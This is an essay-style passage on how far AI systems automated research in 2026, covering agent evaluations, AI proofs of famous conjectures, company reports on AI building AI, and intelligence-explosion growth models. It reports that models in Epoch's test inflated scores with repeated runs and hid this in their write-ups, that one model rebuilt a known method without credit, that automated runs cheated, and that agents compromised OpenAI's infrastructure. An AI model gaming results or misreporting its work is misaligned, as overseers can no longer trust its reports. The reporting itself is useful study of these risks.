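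Generation time depends on institutions as well as machines. A round of improvement may have to wait for a safety test, a delivery of chips or a manager's approval, and people can deliberately change some of these delays. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, and he mentions enforced pauses and limits on monthly progress as possible restrictions. A legal minimum of one month per round would rule out a singularity just as a physical minimum would, provided people could enforce it against every developer.

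Such models still describe a laboratory only as a source of delay or output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into interdependent tasks and distinguishes making AI cheaper from enabling it to do more of the tasks that only humans could do. This is closer to how a laboratory works, but the model leaves out limits on experiments and training. It also assumes that companies allocate people and computers to produce as much research as possible, which excludes a company that slows its work because its engineers disagree about whether to continue.

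Rapid AI progress would affect people outside the laboratory even if it were not heading for infinity. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has an upper limit, so their model contains no true singularity. They still estimate about a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Ord makes the same point with a simpler case. If AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the curve, ten years of discoveries would arrive every year.

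## Tests and observations of AI systems that do research

How much AI can speed up research depends partly on how much of the work it can do without people. In 2026, researchers tested this by giving whole projects to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out long tasks on a computer. The agents did badly, but in the same year AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics.

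### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent with a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave the agent the central questions of papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so it could not look up the findings. One or two of each paper's original authors, who had spent months on the same question, graded the agent's answer as if it were a conference submission. Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review.

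One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other required the agent to design a way to detect when the data in a table has changed so much that a model's predictions may be unreliable. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web.

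The graders gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Yet the agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the results. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for more readable papers. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

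The agents lacked judgment. They started with ideas similar to the authors' own but dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found nothing useful and concluded that no such signal would work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again.

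The graders knew that a machine had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but this is unlikely to explain such low scores, since the agents' own reviewing program never accepted a draft either. When the team repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. But two papers are a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research rather than on work that raises a known score.

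### A training method to rediscover

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test with a numerical standard of success. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, without internet access, to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing one. Epoch then compared their gains with SDPO's.

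On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15 percent when Epoch compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains made outside the task's rules. Even this improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method's score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the method's true level. The transcripts show that both models recognized the problem and went ahead. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. Kirgis and colleagues found nothing like this, and their agents readily gave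 up attractive claims. The task may explain the difference, because Epoch's agents were trying to raise a score.

Before Epoch published, companies released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO without acknowledging it, but did not match the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. So a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could get every experiment to run, but getting a new method to work well is evidently harder than that.

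The newer models also show how quickly such a test becomes outdated. Once a model has been exposed to the paper, the task no longer measures invention, so Epoch needs a new discovery for each generation of models. Epoch has tested more recent systems on ordinary work instead. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees.

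### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics gives the opposite impression. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of extremely hard problems with known answers. The best model solved about 5 percent of them when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a revised version. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98 percent.

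AI systems also settled questions nobody had been able to answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* describes a series of results that began in May, when an OpenAI model resolved a Paul Erdős conjecture about distances between points. In September the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

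On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Two independent groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Before the announcement, skilled forecasters had estimated a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

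Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work toward a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps that Alpöge admitted he had not yet mastered, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. Romero (2026) writes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages. In a news story excerpted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the partnership to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

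Humans did less of the work in a paper that the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted three days later. It gives a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as towns on an electricity grid. Researchers had sought for decades a method that, like this one, uses no randomness and takes time proportional to the size of the network. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

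Systems that do this still fail to write an acceptable conference paper, probably in part because research decisions are harder to check than proofs. A model can propose thousands of flawed steps toward a proof, and Lean will reject every one that does not follow. No comparable program can tell an agent that it has abandoned a good hypothesis too early. It is unknown whether the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations can recognize a good paper, because both papers were bad.

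This unevenness matters for Good's argument, which starts from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. The systems of 2026 surpass nearly everyone at proving theorems but are still poor at running an AI research project. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis converts the solar system into computers to do it. Yudkowsky called the proof the expected warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But the system that produced it lacked the broad abilities of Bostrom's machine, so the proof is weaker evidence that those abilities are close than it would have seemed in 2014.

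Philosophers have also questioned what such a proof is worth. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. Some AI proofs come closer to this than others. Human experts have already unpacked OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Jonathan Keating of Oxford says it combines many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together. But an intelligence explosion does not depend on human insight, since a training method can improve a machine even if nobody knows why it works. A lack of understanding would matter more to the people trying to supervise the process.

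### AI at work on software and on other AI

Software has some of the same advantages as mathematics. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, published by the programmer Jarred Sumner in July 2026, describes how Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, into the programming language Rust. Under his supervision, Claude rewrote about 535,000 lines in 11 days. To read them all in that time, Sumner would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day. But people had already decided what Bun should do, and the old version provided a standard for the new one.

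AI companies now give agents similar work on AI itself. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added in May. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast. By April, Claude Mythos Preview had made it about 52 times as fast.

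A more open-ended project studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 percent of the gap between poor and ideal supervision, while a group of Claude agents closed 97 percent. The agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as many as the two people. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

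In another Anthropic experiment, reported in Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI*, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 ideas for correcting the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The resulting training method brought the early version much closer to the finished Opus 4.8 on ten behaviour problems. This shows that an AI system can improve a more capable one. But the experiment aimed to improve conduct rather than intelligence, and human developers had already produced the finished version. Anthropic also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 automated research runs.

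OpenAI has asked its researchers where their ideas came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers working on pretraining, the long first stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding assistant. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Researchers in later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

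### Who chose, who thought and who judged

Ihde said that Kasparov lost the 1997 chess match to the combination of a machine and its programmers. The same claim about AI systems doing research in 2026 is easier to test by looking at each research job separately.

| Case | Chose the problem | Had the main ideas | Checked the work | Judged its worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow evaluations | Original authors | Agents | AI reviewers, then original authors | Original authors |
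| Epoch's training task | Epoch | Models, partly from known methods | Epoch | Epoch |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Mathematicians | Models | Comparison with known answers | Epoch |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, then Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | Lean and independent experts | Mathematicians |
| Minimum spanning trees | Computer scientists | GPT-6.2 Astra | The three human authors | The authors and their field |
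| Bun | Sumner | Bun's programmers, then Claude | Sumner, with automatic checks | Sumner |
| Weak supervising strong | Anthropic researchers | Claude agents | Scoring rules written by people | Anthropic researchers |
| Opus 4.8's behaviour | Anthropic researchers | Claude Sonnet 5 | Tests and monitoring | Anthropic researchers |

The claim holds in the sense that every row involves both people and machines, but that would be true of any machine that people built and switched on. The table is more useful for showing which jobs people kept. They still chose every problem and judged every result, although checking is now partly automatic. Ideas no longer came only from people, who contributed few of them in the spanning-tree paper.

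The people who ran these projects set the tasks because they wanted particular results, which does not show that machines are unable to choose problems. For an intelligence explosion, a person might need to choose only once, by telling a system to build a better successor. The harder choices come afterwards, such as which hypothesis to pursue and when to abandon it, and the agents in the shadow evaluations made these choices badly.

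There are also signs that models are getting better at choosing the next step in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, compared the answers. It preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025 and in 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. These figures do not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose cases in which the researchers had made mistakes. The rise between the two models is better evidence than either figure alone.

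### Why a test score is not a growth rate

A better score shows that a model can do more, but not that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a November 2026 pilot study by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, comes closer to measuring whether it does. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

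Suppose the figure of 1.8 applied to all AI research and to every new generation of models. If each generation required twice as much research as the one before, it would take about 11 percent longer to develop than its predecessor. If it required only 1.5 times as much, it would take about 17 percent less time. The test result is therefore compatible with progress either slowing down or speeding up, depending on the returns to research. METR also tested a single, well-defined task, the kind AI does best.

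Estimates of the strength of the whole feedback loop differ widely. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. Epoch's test and the shadow evaluations cannot settle the disagreement because they measured what particular models could do in a few projects.

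The companies have much more data, but it is hard to interpret. OpenAI estimated in the November instalment of *Research acceleration* that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success rates varied by job, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing code that serves models to users. OpenAI warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. If they learned to give agents the tasks agents do well, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

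OpenAI also rates its models on how much they could speed up AI development. In July, none of the GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" level, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since become the company's first public model to reach it. The new rating is a sign of rapid progress, but it doesn't measure a growth rate either.

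### What will set the pace

Anthropic expects the remaining human work to matter less than critics suppose. It argues that ideas that change the field come years apart, and most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already very good at such work. Anthropic writes that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a more than 60 percent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

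OpenAI is working toward a similar system, with more emphasis on supervision. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" and aims to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. It also says people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI later wrote that its reports should not be read as an intention to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

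Anthropic also argues that AI would greatly accelerate research even if it never learned to choose good problems. But people would then have to choose them, which would be a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. If choosing problems is 5 percent of the work and people still do all of that part, a team can finish at most 20 times as much as before. To exceed that limit, AI would need the judgment that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

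Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, who all took part in the shadow evaluations, set out a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on AI's abilities. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, which fits the contrast between the proofs and the rejected papers.

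One of Anthropic's own examples supports these critiques. In its first weeks on a security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, and the difficulty shifted from finding flaws to repairing them quickly enough. But this example concerns AI's effects on the rest of the world. An AI company can change its methods much faster than hospitals or governments can, so its research could accelerate while most other institutions changed slowly.

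Even there, organizations affect the pace. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused one kind of training for the latest models it planned to release. In August it further restricted work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra in this kind of training fell by 59 percent, but increased work on other models made up about 85 percent of the drop.
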